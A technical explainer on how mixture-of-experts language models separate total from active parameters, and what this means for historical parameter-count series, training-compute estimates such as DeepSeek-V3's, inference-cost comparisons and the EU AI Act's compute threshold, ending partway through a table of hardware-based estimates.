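# How mixture-of-experts models affect parameter counts, effective-compute estimates and training-compute thresholds

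## How does a mixture-of-experts model separate parameters from compute?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which a learned router sends each token of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and since 2017 engineers have used it to build language models much larger than their available compute would otherwise allow. Such a model is *sparse*, meaning that it uses only part of its parameters on each token, whereas a *dense* model uses all of them.

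A model's parameter count used to be a fair guide to its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training). A sparse model has two parameter counts, the total and the number used for each token, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. Its training compute scales with the smaller one. This matters outside engineering because researchers have used parameter counts to chart the history of the field, forecasters have estimated how much more each unit of compute achieves as methods improve, and the European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models above a certain amount of training compute.

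### Tokens, parameters and the feed-forward layer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The web pages collected for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers by which the model multiplies these vectors. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

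Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model scores the other tokens in view for relevance and blends in an average of their contents, weighted by those scores. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that widens it (typically fourfold), applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width.

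In the standard layer that Kaplan and colleagues describe, with vectors of width *d*, attention has 4*d*² weights and the feed-forward layer has 8*d*². The feed-forward layer therefore has two thirds of the weights, and mixture-of-experts designs usually change this part.

### Routing, and a toy layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, each with its own weights, and adds a router. The router is a small matrix that multiplies the token's vector to produce one score per expert. The layer keeps the highest few scores and rescales them to add up to one. Only the chosen experts process the token, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by the rescaled scores. Experts are chosen separately for each token, so neighbouring words may go to different ones. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) described roughly this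 scheme and used it in models of up to 137 billion parameters.

A toy layer with 64 experts of equal size, 4 of which process each token, stores 16 times as many expert weights as it uses per token. Doubling the number of experts to 128 while still using 4 per token doubles storage but leaves the work per token unchanged, apart from a slightly larger router. Keeping 64 experts but using 8 per token doubles the work without changing storage, so a designer can choose the two quantities separately within this layer.

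Shazeer and colleagues added parameters to recurrent networks, the type that transformers later displaced, while holding compute at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per token. Each token used 4 experts of about a million weights each, while the total number of experts rose from 4 to 4,096. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than models with the same compute per token and no spare experts. The weights that are idle for one token still contribute to the model's performance because other tokens use them.

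That depends on the router spreading tokens across the experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that a router tends to settle on the same few experts, because the favoured ones train faster and are then chosen more often. In the toy layer this would leave 60 of the 64 experts stored but unused. To discourage this, they added a penalty to the training objective. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, describes another remedy, which lowers an expert's score a little when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underloaded.

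### From one layer to a whole model

The rest of the model is always active. Attention runs on every token. So do shared experts, which some designs place beside the routed ones to handle, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) puts it, "general patterns". So do the routers, and the matrices at either end of the model that convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions (the embeddings). Write *A* for all these always-active weights, *L* for the number of MoE layers, *n* for the routed experts in each layer, *k* for the number each token uses, and *E* for the weights of one expert. Then

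total parameters = *A* + *L* × *n* × *E*

active parameters = *A* + *L* × *k* × *E*

Suppose the toy layer also has attention worth 2 units and one shared expert worth 1 unit. The total is then 3 + 64 = 67 units and the active count is 3 + 4 = 7, so the ratio of total to active parameters falls from 16 to about 9.6. The always-active parts make up 4% of the stored weights but 43% of the weights in use.

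DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows the same pattern at full scale. It has 61 layers. The first three contain ordinary feed-forward networks, and each of the other 58 contains 1 shared expert and 256 routed ones, of which a token uses 8. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, list the weights of each component. Multiplying their counts by the number of layers, and by the share of experts in use, gives the following (in billions of parameters, with small differences from rounding):

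| Component | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input and output embeddings | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Whole model | 671.0 | 37.6 |

DeepSeek-AI reports 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active per token. The input embedding is a table lookup that involves no multiplication. Excluding it gives 36.6 billion active parameters, so the published figure is about right whether or not the embedding is counted. Attention makes up under 2% of the stored weights but 30% of the active ones. The nine experts a token uses in each MoE layer together have exactly as many weights as one ordinary feed-forward network in the first three layers. The two kinds of layer therefore use nearly the same compute per token, although the MoE layer stores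 almost 29 times as many feed-forward weights.

The ratio of total to active parameters varies between mixture-of-experts models. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in late 2023, has 46.7 billion total and 13 billion active parameters according to *Assembly of Experts*, a ratio of 3.6. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion and 21 billion, a ratio of 11, and DeepSeek-V3 has a ratio of 18. For a dense model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the two counts are the same. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) lists two small models with 1.89 billion expert parameters each, one of which uses all of them on every token while the other uses 0.24 billion. The first therefore does about eight times as much feed-forward work per token, even though the two models have the same stored size.

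### The formula for training compute

The usual estimate of a dense language model's training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The 6 is the number of these operations that involve one weight when the model trains on one token.

In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each weight multiplies one number, and the product goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP per weight. (Some authors count the pair as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts two, in line with how chip makers usually quote peak speeds. The figures from Shazeer and colleagues above count one.)

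The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. At each layer it computes how the error changes with the layer's weights, which the training algorithm uses to adjust them, and how the error changes with the layer's inputs, which the layer below uses to continue the calculation. Each of these computations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes another 4 FLOP per weight. A matrix with 4 million weights therefore takes about 8 million FLOP forward and 16 million backward for each token, or 24 million in total.

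In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to an example model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula omits some work, chiefly the comparisons between tokens in attention, which require operations but involve no weights. Kaplan and colleagues show that these are a small part of the total as long as the width of the model's vectors is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the sequence. DeepSeek-V3 easily met this condition in its main training run, with a width of 7,168 and sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The condition can fail for small models or very long texts.

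A more basic assumption is that every weight takes part in processing every token. In a dense model this is true by construction. In a sparse model it fails for the routed experts. If the router passes over an expert, the expert's weights multiply nothing in the forward pass. They have then had no influence on the prediction, so the error does not depend on them and the backward pass has nothing to compute for them either. All 6 operations disappear. The formula for a sparse model is therefore

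training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills in its database of models, likewise counts only the active experts. The Commission's guidelines define the formula using total rather than active parameters, but give it only for "some dense" language models, where the two counts are the same.

The same result follows from counting all the parameters but only the tokens each expert processes. In the toy layer, each expert processes an average of 4 out of every 64 tokens, so training 64 units of weights on a sixteenth of the tokens takes as much compute as training 4 units on all of them. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, but with a balanced load each routed expert processed only about 460 billion of them.

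For DeepSeek-V3, the active parameter count gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

### Why one number used to be enough

In a dense model, compute per token and memory are both fixed multiples of the number of parameters. Each parameter takes 2 FLOP per token to run the model, 6 FLOP per token to train it, and 2 bytes of memory in a common number format. Before sparse models spread, someone who knew one of these three quantities could therefore work out the other two. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy (2019)* found that, across several applications of deep learning, the operations per training step grew roughly in line with the number of parameters once models passed 30 to 100 million parameters. Total training compute also depended on the number of training tokens, but a much larger size was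 a reasonable sign that a model had taken much more compute to train.

A sparse model's memory use still grows with its parameter count, but its compute per token need not. By Zhang and Su's count, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1,250 gigabytes, whereas those of a dense model with the same compute per token would take up around 70. Shazeer and colleagues had already shown this separation in 2017. Of their large models, the one that used the least compute had 4.3 billion parameters, while the best dense model then published on the same benchmark had 151 million. The sparse model used 6% as much compute per step.

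Historical series of parameter counts measure model size, so a reader who treats them as a record of compute is assuming the link between size and compute that holds for dense models. Estimates of algorithmic progress and the compute thresholds written into law both use training compute, which depends on compute per token. Parameter counts still have a role in the law, according to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which lists them among the criteria by which the European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk. None of these uses depends directly on memory, although memory largely determines what hardware a user needs to run the model.

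Effective compute is training compute (called "physical FLOP" in a forecasting model by Epoch AI) multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If today's methods reach the same performance with a quarter of the operations that the reference methods needed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's main training run comes to a third of that threshold when the formula uses active parameters, and six times the threshold when it wrongly uses total parameters.

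## What do historical parameter counts show once sparse models are included?

The main public series of model sizes comes from Epoch AI's database, and Our World in Data plots the same data. Both count total parameters, so for sparse models their charts are a poor guide to how much computation a model does per token.

### What the two series count

Epoch AI's documentation defines "Parameters" as the number of learnable parameters in a model. The fields include batch size, power draw and two measures of hardware utilisation, but none records active parameters or marks a model as sparse. Someone who knows the active count can enter it only in the free-text notes.

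The database has a parameter count for 2,377 of its 3,731 models (64%) and a training-compute figure for 1,429 (38%). Parameter counts are easier to find because they can often be calculated from the published architecture, even when the developer never states them. Estimating training compute also requires the amount of training data, or the hardware and the running time. This makes it tempting to use parameter count as a proxy for compute, especially for models with no compute figure to check it against.

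Epoch's compute estimates include only the active experts, while its parameter counts include all of them. For a dense model, dividing training compute by six times the parameter count gives the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 671 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about 0.8 trillion tokens, but the model was trained on 14.8 trillion.

Epoch AI labels each record "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). These grades describe uncertainty about the recorded number, not the gap between total and active parameters. A total published by the developer may be exactly right and still be more than 30 times the number of active parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 33 times as many total as active parameters.

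Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* counts all the learnable variables or weights in each model. The notes beside the chart say that "giant models" with billions or trillions of parameters have "a significant computational cost", but do not mention sparse models. The description of cost fits a dense model with a trillion parameters, but a sparse one may use only 3% of its weights on each token.

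The chart is now part of a combined page, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, where readers can switch between parameters, training computation and training data. The page explains in some detail how Epoch estimates compute, but again doesn't mention sparse models. The new layout is still an improvement because readers can check whether a model that stands out on size also stands out on compute.

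### How the 2022 study of model sizes handled sparse models

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, an early analysis of these data, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted trends to the sizes of 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. Until 2018, model size doubled about every 39 months. After 2018, a single trend line gives a doubling time of about 4 months.

"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" suggests that two separate groups of models might describe the later period better. Since 2020 there had been many language models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but few in between, which the paper calls the parameter gap. Models below the gap doubled in size about every 8 months, while those above it showed no trend.

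The study includes sparse models at their total size in its trend lines, but leaves them out when comparing model size with training compute because they scale so differently from dense models. Above the gap, language models seemed to shrink over time. The researchers suspected that Switch and GShard, two large sparse models from Google, were responsible, and the line became flat when they removed the two. Only 12 language models lay above the gap, so two early sparse ones were enough to tilt the trend.

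They also excluded Word2Vec (large), a 2014 system with around 10 billion parameters. It was a word embedding, a table in which each word uses only its own row, and they judged it too unlike the other systems to belong in the trend. Much the same argument applies to Switch and GShard, which also store far more parameters than they use on any one token.

Villalobos and colleagues describe GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the first language model to pass the gap and as ten times the size of any earlier one. This is true of dense models, but the largest sparse model that Shazeer and colleagues trained in 2017 had 137.7 billion total parameters, nearly four fifths of GPT-3's 175 billion.

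For 2018 to 2022, the 8-month doubling time for models below the gap is a safer estimate of ordinary model growth than the 4-month figure. The 8-month estimate excludes Switch and GShard. The 4-month figure depends on the cluster of very large models, and the single trend line it comes from explains only about 31% of the variation in model size.

### Total and active sizes since 2017

The table below gives total and active parameter counts for models that set records or come up often in discussions of size. The recent figures come from the developers' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which releases its models under the name Kimi, announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion total parameters (Kimi, 2026), of which 104 billion are active according to the Kimi model card. *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on hardware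 for running large models, lists Llama 3.1 405B as dense.

The sizes of GShard, Switch, Wu Dao 2.0, GLaM, GPT-3 and PaLM are the commonly quoted ones. For the 2017 model, the active column uses multiply-and-add operations per word. In Shazeer and colleagues' dense comparison models, this number equals the number of weights outside the embedding and output layers.

| Model | Year | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Total ÷ active |
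|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse LSTM (Google) | 2017 | 137.7 | about 0.01 | about 14,000 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 | 175 | 1 |
| GShard (Google) | 2020 | 600 | no common figure | – |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | 2021 | 1,600 | no common figure | – |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (Beijing Academy of AI) | 2021 | 1,750 | no common figure | – |
| GLaM (Google) | 2021 | 1,200 | 97 | 12 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 | 540 | 1 |
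| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1,050 | 52 | 20 |

Four of the five most recent models have between 32 and 52 billion active parameters, which puts them inside the gap of 20 to 70 billion where Villalobos and colleagues found few models. Their total parameter counts are all far above that gap.

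Neither column is exact, because developers disagree about which weights count as active. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives two figures for a 31.7-billion-parameter model. Under a convention of the chip maker NVIDIA, which leaves out the input embedding, 3.31 billion parameters are active. Including the embedding raises the count by 13%, to 3.75 billion. For DeepSeek-V3 the same choice changes the count by under 3%, since the embedding is a much smaller part of a large model. *KITE* (2026) also leaves out the output layer, although that layer takes part in the arithmetic for each token.

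A model's total parameter count also depends on what is bundled with it. For the August 2026 release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, NVIDIA (2026) gives 1.65 trillion, while SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports 1.6 trillion for the earlier preview and 1.7 trillion on the August model card. NVIDIA's description includes an attached module that drafts tokens in advance to speed up text generation, which may account for some of the difference. The active parameter count is 49 billion in each case.

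Parameter counts also depend on whether they include a model's image components. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 3. *MoE Model Sparsity*, an online set of charts, gives 673 billion and 39 billion for the language model alone.

Lookup tables are harder to classify. Some recent models store a large table of vectors for short sequences of tokens and read only a few rows at a time. *MoE Model Sparsity* reports that such a table holds about 31 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters in LongCat Flash Lite. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes a table of 51 billion parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, alongside only 6 billion active parameters. Like routed experts, the rows are idle most of the time, but reading one takes almost no arithmetic. Word2Vec posed a similar problem for the 2022 study.

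### What the growth rates look like

Growth rates depend heavily on which models are included. Total parameter count rose from 137.7 billion in Shazeer and colleagues' largest model (January 2017) to about 1.6 trillion in Switch (January 2021). It grew by a factor of about 11.6 overall, or about 1.85 a year.

For dense models over much the same period, the answer is very different. The larger version of the original Transformer, from June 2017, had 213 million parameters, and GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion. Size therefore rose by a factor of about 820 in just under three years, or between nine and ten times a year. (Starting from the smaller, 65-million-parameter version in the same paper gives about 14 times a year, so the choice of starting model matters too.)

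The sparse series grows slowly because it starts so high, and its starting point is nearly arbitrary. Shazeer and colleagues trained sparse models with 32 to 131,072 experts on their largest dataset. The parameter count rose from about 0.1 billion to 137.7 billion, while the work per word rose only from 8.4 million to 9.7 million operations. With enough memory, they could have added more experts and reported an even higher count.

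The largest model had a perplexity of 29.2, worse than the 28.9 of the version with half as many experts. The researchers suggest that the layer may have become too sparse. They needed 128 processors to hold the largest model's weights, compared with 32 for most of the other models, and each processor ran at about a quarter of its speed on a dense baseline. Villalobos and colleagues include only the largest model from each paper. That rule is sensible for dense models, but for this paper it would select a model that did worse than a smaller one.

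GPT-3 has only 1.3 times as many total parameters as the 2017 model, but about 18,000 times as many weights in use. The second figure is only a rough comparison because the 2017 model is a recurrent network that processes whole words. A chart of total parameters would show little growth from 2017 to 2020, even though the computation leading models did on each piece of text increased greatly.

More recently, the distortion has reversed. Between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total parameters rose by a factor of 4.0, from 405 billion to 1.6 trillion, while active parameters fell by a factor of 8.3, from 405 billion to 49 billion. A historical series can correctly show either rapid growth or a steep fall between the two models, depending on which count it uses.

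Successive models from one developer give a cleaner comparison, though here too the two counts can move at different speeds:

| From | To | Change in total | Change in active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | × 2.4 | × 1.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 4 | × 1.6 | × 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | × 2.8 | × 3.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same two sizes as V3, according to DeepSeek's model card. In the first two pairs, most of the growth came from weights that are idle on any given token. The Korean model A.X K2 is an extreme case. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers increased the model's total size by raising the number of routed experts from 192 to 256, while keeping active parameters at 33 billion.

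*MoE Model Sparsity* concludes from its charts that the active share of parameters is falling over time. That share rose with Kimi K3, released in July 2026, whose active parameters grew faster than its total, lowering the ratio of total to active parameters from 31 to 27. The long-run decline in active share still seems right, since the ratio was 12 for GLaM in 2021 and 18 for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, but the ratio has not changed at a steady rate that could be used to convert a series of totals into active counts.

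The total parameter counts of the largest models with published sizes have grown slowly. They rose by a factor of 1.75 from Switch in January 2021 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, or about 1.1 times a year. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release up to that point. This growth is slow partly because several leading developers no longer disclose the sizes of their best models, so the recent data consist mostly of open-weight models.

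### Which count answers which question

Total parameters are the right count for estimating memory use. *HyPAIC* puts the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 900 gigabytes in a 4-bit number format, and those of Kimi K2.5 at 562.5. Kimi K2.5 is a successor to K2 with the same total and active sizes. Both figures work out to 0.56 bytes per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would need about 230 gigabytes in the same format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about four times as much memory as Llama, although it uses an eighth as many weights on each token.

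Villalobos and colleagues tracked model size partly because scaling beyond trillions of parameters might stall if chips could not hold the weights. Memory was also one of their explanations for the parameter gap. A single processor could hold 1 to 2 billion parameters during training, and a single machine with 8 or 16 processors could hold about 20 billion. Larger models had to be split across machines, which took a large, fixed amount of engineering work. Under this explanation, a sparse model should be counted in the series at its total size, since its idle experts still have to be stored.

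Active parameters are a better guide than total parameters to arithmetic per token, and so to training compute once the number of training tokens is known, but they can still mislead. *KITE* warns that its active counts are not measurements of the resources used to run a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active parameters than DeepSeek-V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion), yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it needs only 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 with a million tokens of context. At that length, comparisons between tokens account for most of the computation, and the new model uses a form of attention that requires less of it.

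Neither total nor active parameter count measures capability well across generations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, less than half of DeepSeek-V3.2's total and about a third of its active count. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash (the model before fine-tuning) scored higher than V3.2 on most benchmarks, including 68.3% against 65.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Better data and methods presumably compensated for the smaller size.

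Some evidence suggests that total size matters for knowledge within a generation of models. The DeepSeek researchers attribute V4-Flash's weaker results on knowledge tests, relative to V4-Pro, to its smaller parameter scale. However, V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of storage and compute. Shazeer and colleagues separated them better by holding the work per word almost constant, and found that extra experts helped up to 68.9 billion total parameters. Their models were recurrent networks, so the point at which extra experts stop helping may be quite different now.

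Leaving sparse models out keeps the series consistent, because a dense model's parameter count tracks its compute per token. Villalobos and colleagues excluded sparse models from their comparison of the two for this reason. The exclusion mattered little in 2022, but most of the largest published models since then have been sparse. In the table above, a dense-only series would run from GPT-3 to PaLM and stop in 2024 at Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller than PaLM. A reader could conclude that growth had ended.

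The most informative option is to report both total and active parameters, which *MoE Model Sparsity* plots against each other for each model. It also measures sparsity as the share of experts that a token uses, which is often the only figure in an announcement. This can differ considerably from the share of parameters that are active. Kimi said at launch that K3 activates 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%. Applying that share to all 2.8 trillion parameters would give 50 billion active parameters. The actual figure is 104 billion, or 3.7%, because attention and other always-active parts count in full for every token.

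### Sizes that developers do not publish

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model in 2023. Outsiders have tried to infer the sizes of such closed models from their price and how fast they produce text, because a larger model should be slower and more expensive to run. For a sparse model, however, it is not obvious whether "larger" should refer to total or active parameters.

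An issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, argues that a sparse model costs more to run than a dense model of its active size and less than one of its total size. Where the cost falls in that range depends on the kind of work. When a service reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together and spends most of the time on arithmetic, so the cost is close to that of a dense model with as many parameters as the sparse model has active.

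A model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. A service handles many users' tokens in one batch, and for each batch its chips must fetch the weights from memory. With a large batch, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, the two take equal time at a batch of about 300 tokens. To answer quickly, a service must use smaller batches, which reduce the time its chips spend exchanging data, and then the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic.

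A sparse model loses most of its advantage when chips process many users' tokens in one batch. Each token needs only a few experts, but different users' tokens need different ones. Suppose each token uses 2 of 16 experts and the router spreads tokens evenly. The chance that a batch of 50 tokens leaves a particular expert unused is (14/16)⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, so the chips must fetch nearly all the weights for almost every batch.

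Epoch gives an example to show that services do work in this range. With Llama 3.3 70B on eight H100 chips and a batch of 300, the arithmetic for each token takes around 5 milliseconds, and exchanging data between chips within the feed-forward layers adds 2.7 milliseconds. The provider Fireworks was already delivering a token about every 5 milliseconds in total, so it could not have been using batches near that size.

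To put a number on the effect, Epoch takes GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion total parameters, with 16 experts of which each token uses 2, and attention worth 55 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures. They imply about 109 billion parameters per expert, and 55 + 2 × 109 gives 273 billion active parameters, in line with Epoch's figure of 275 billion. Epoch then estimates, for each part of the cost, the size of a dense model that would cost the same:

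| Part of the cost | Dense model with the same cost (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 |
| Number of layers to run in sequence | 400 |
| Data moved between chips | 635 |
| Weights read from memory | 1,800 |

More layers make a model slower because layers must run one after another and each adds a communication delay. Sparse models tend to have fewer, wider layers than dense models of the same total size, which reduces the total delay.

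For fast generation, Epoch ignores arithmetic and takes a weighted geometric mean of the other three, with half the weight on memory and a quarter on each of the other two. This gives 1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion, about half of GPT-4's assumed total and 3.5 times its active count. As a rule of thumb, a model that stores 8 times as many parameters as it uses costs about as much to run in this mode as a dense model half its size. If it stores 4 times as many, the equivalent dense model is about 65% of its size.

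The weights in this average depend on a judgement about how time divides between memory and communication. Counting only memory would give 1.8 trillion, and counting only communication would give about 500 billion. Epoch's more general formula, which uses only the number of experts and the number active, gives about 820 billion for GPT-4, so two versions of the same method differ by some 15%.

Epoch concludes that total size is probably easier to guess from speed than active size is. Running the rule of thumb backwards shows why. Suppose a closed model is as fast and as cheap to run as a dense model with 200 billion parameters. The table shows what it might be:

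| Total ÷ active | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | about 310 | about 77 |
| 8 | 400 | 50 |

The possible totals span a factor of 2, and the possible active counts span a factor of 4. The gap would probably widen at the total-to-active ratios of 20 to 33 now common among large open models, but Epoch calibrated its rule on much less sparse models.

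Variation in the number of bytes per parameter is another source of error, because speed depends on how many bytes the chips read. A common 16-bit format uses 2 bytes per parameter, while the 4-bit format in *HyPAIC* uses about 0.56. An observer who guesses the wrong format could therefore misestimate the number of parameters by a factor of about 3.6. This is a practical concern because DeepSeek already stores the routed experts of its V4 models in a 4-bit format.

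Price indicates a model's size less reliably than speed does, because it includes the seller's margin. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.7 times the total parameters of Mistral Large 4, also open, and twice the active parameters. But it costs 4.3 times as much for input tokens ($3.00 per million against $0.70) and 7.1 times as much for output tokens ($15.00 against $2.10). Estimating Kimi K3's size by scaling Mistral Large 4's in proportion to output price would give a total of about 7.5 trillion parameters.

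The previous issue of the newsletter argued that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet have significantly fewer total parameters than GPT-4, though the evidence supports a decrease better than it supports any specific count. The change in active parameters is less certain. A developer could have reduced the total by making the model denser, in which case the active count might have fallen much less, or even risen.

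Such estimates have wide error bands in the historical series. Epoch's "Likely" grade allows errors of a factor of 10 and its "Speculative" grade a factor of 30, and both cover figures that rest on leaks or partial information. In the table of published sizes, total parameter count differs by only a factor of 16 between GPT-3 in 2020 and Kimi K3 in 2026. A speculative size for a closed model is therefore too uncertain to show whether the largest models are still growing.

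## How is the training compute of a sparse model counted?

Few developers publish their models' training compute, so most figures in public databases are estimates. Epoch AI's documentation describes three ways to estimate training compute: from the operations implied by the architecture and data, from the chips used and how long they ran, and from benchmark scores. Sparsity can cause a different error in each method.

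### The three methods

Estimators calculate a language model's training operations with the earlier formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, Epoch AI leaves inactive experts out of the parameter count.

The hardware method uses a different formula:

training compute ≈ chip-time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform in a given number format, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training operations. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that took about 2,500 days of V100 chip time to train. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so an assumed utilisation of 30% gives a training compute of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

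When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, estimators use benchmark scores instead. They fit a curve to models whose scores and compute are both known, then use it to estimate the new model's compute from its score.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually depends on a guess about utilisation. The two methods give similar results when the inputs are good. Epoch's entry for Llama 2 70B, a dense Meta model, includes both calculations. About 1.72 million hours on A100 chips at 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³, or 9% more.

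The two methods agree less closely across many models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares them on 23 models from Epoch's database and reports that they typically differ by a factor of 1.4. Two of the four researchers, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, also co-wrote Epoch's guide to estimating compute, so the study's support for Epoch's methods is not fully independent.

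### Counting the operations in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developer published the inputs for both calculations. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with active parameters and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with total parameters, as calculated earlier.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a more detailed count of about 250 billion operations per token for training DeepSeek-V3, against 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, DeepSeek-V3's total comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13% more than the simple formula gives.

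The difference comes from attention's comparisons between tokens, which the simple formula omits. The omission tends to matter less for a dense model. In a sparse model, routing reduces the feed-forward work for each token but not the comparisons, so the comparisons make up a larger share of the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, Erben and colleagues find that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a full calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%, even though Llama trained mostly on sequences twice as long as DeepSeek-V3's.

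The formula also leaves out part of the training process. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with an additional module that predicts one token further ahead and can be discarded after training. The module has its own layer and runs the output layer a second time. Based on the component sizes given earlier, it should add about 4% to the operations per token. The published count of 37 billion active parameters does not include it.

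The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only the main training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for that run, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning, which add up to the widely quoted total of 2.788 million. An operation count based on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore covers less work than the 2.788 million chip-hours do. The mismatch is only about 5% here, but it would be larger for a model with a long reinforcement-learning phase.

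### The same model from its chip-hours

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. An H800 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format, the figure Epoch AI uses to convert training compute into cost. An 8-bit format theoretically doubles the speed. The table applies both peaks to the main run's 2.664 million chip-hours, at a range of utilisations.

| Assumed utilisation | 16-bit peak (10²⁴ FLOP) | 8-bit peak (10²⁴ FLOP) |
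|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 40% | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 11.4 |

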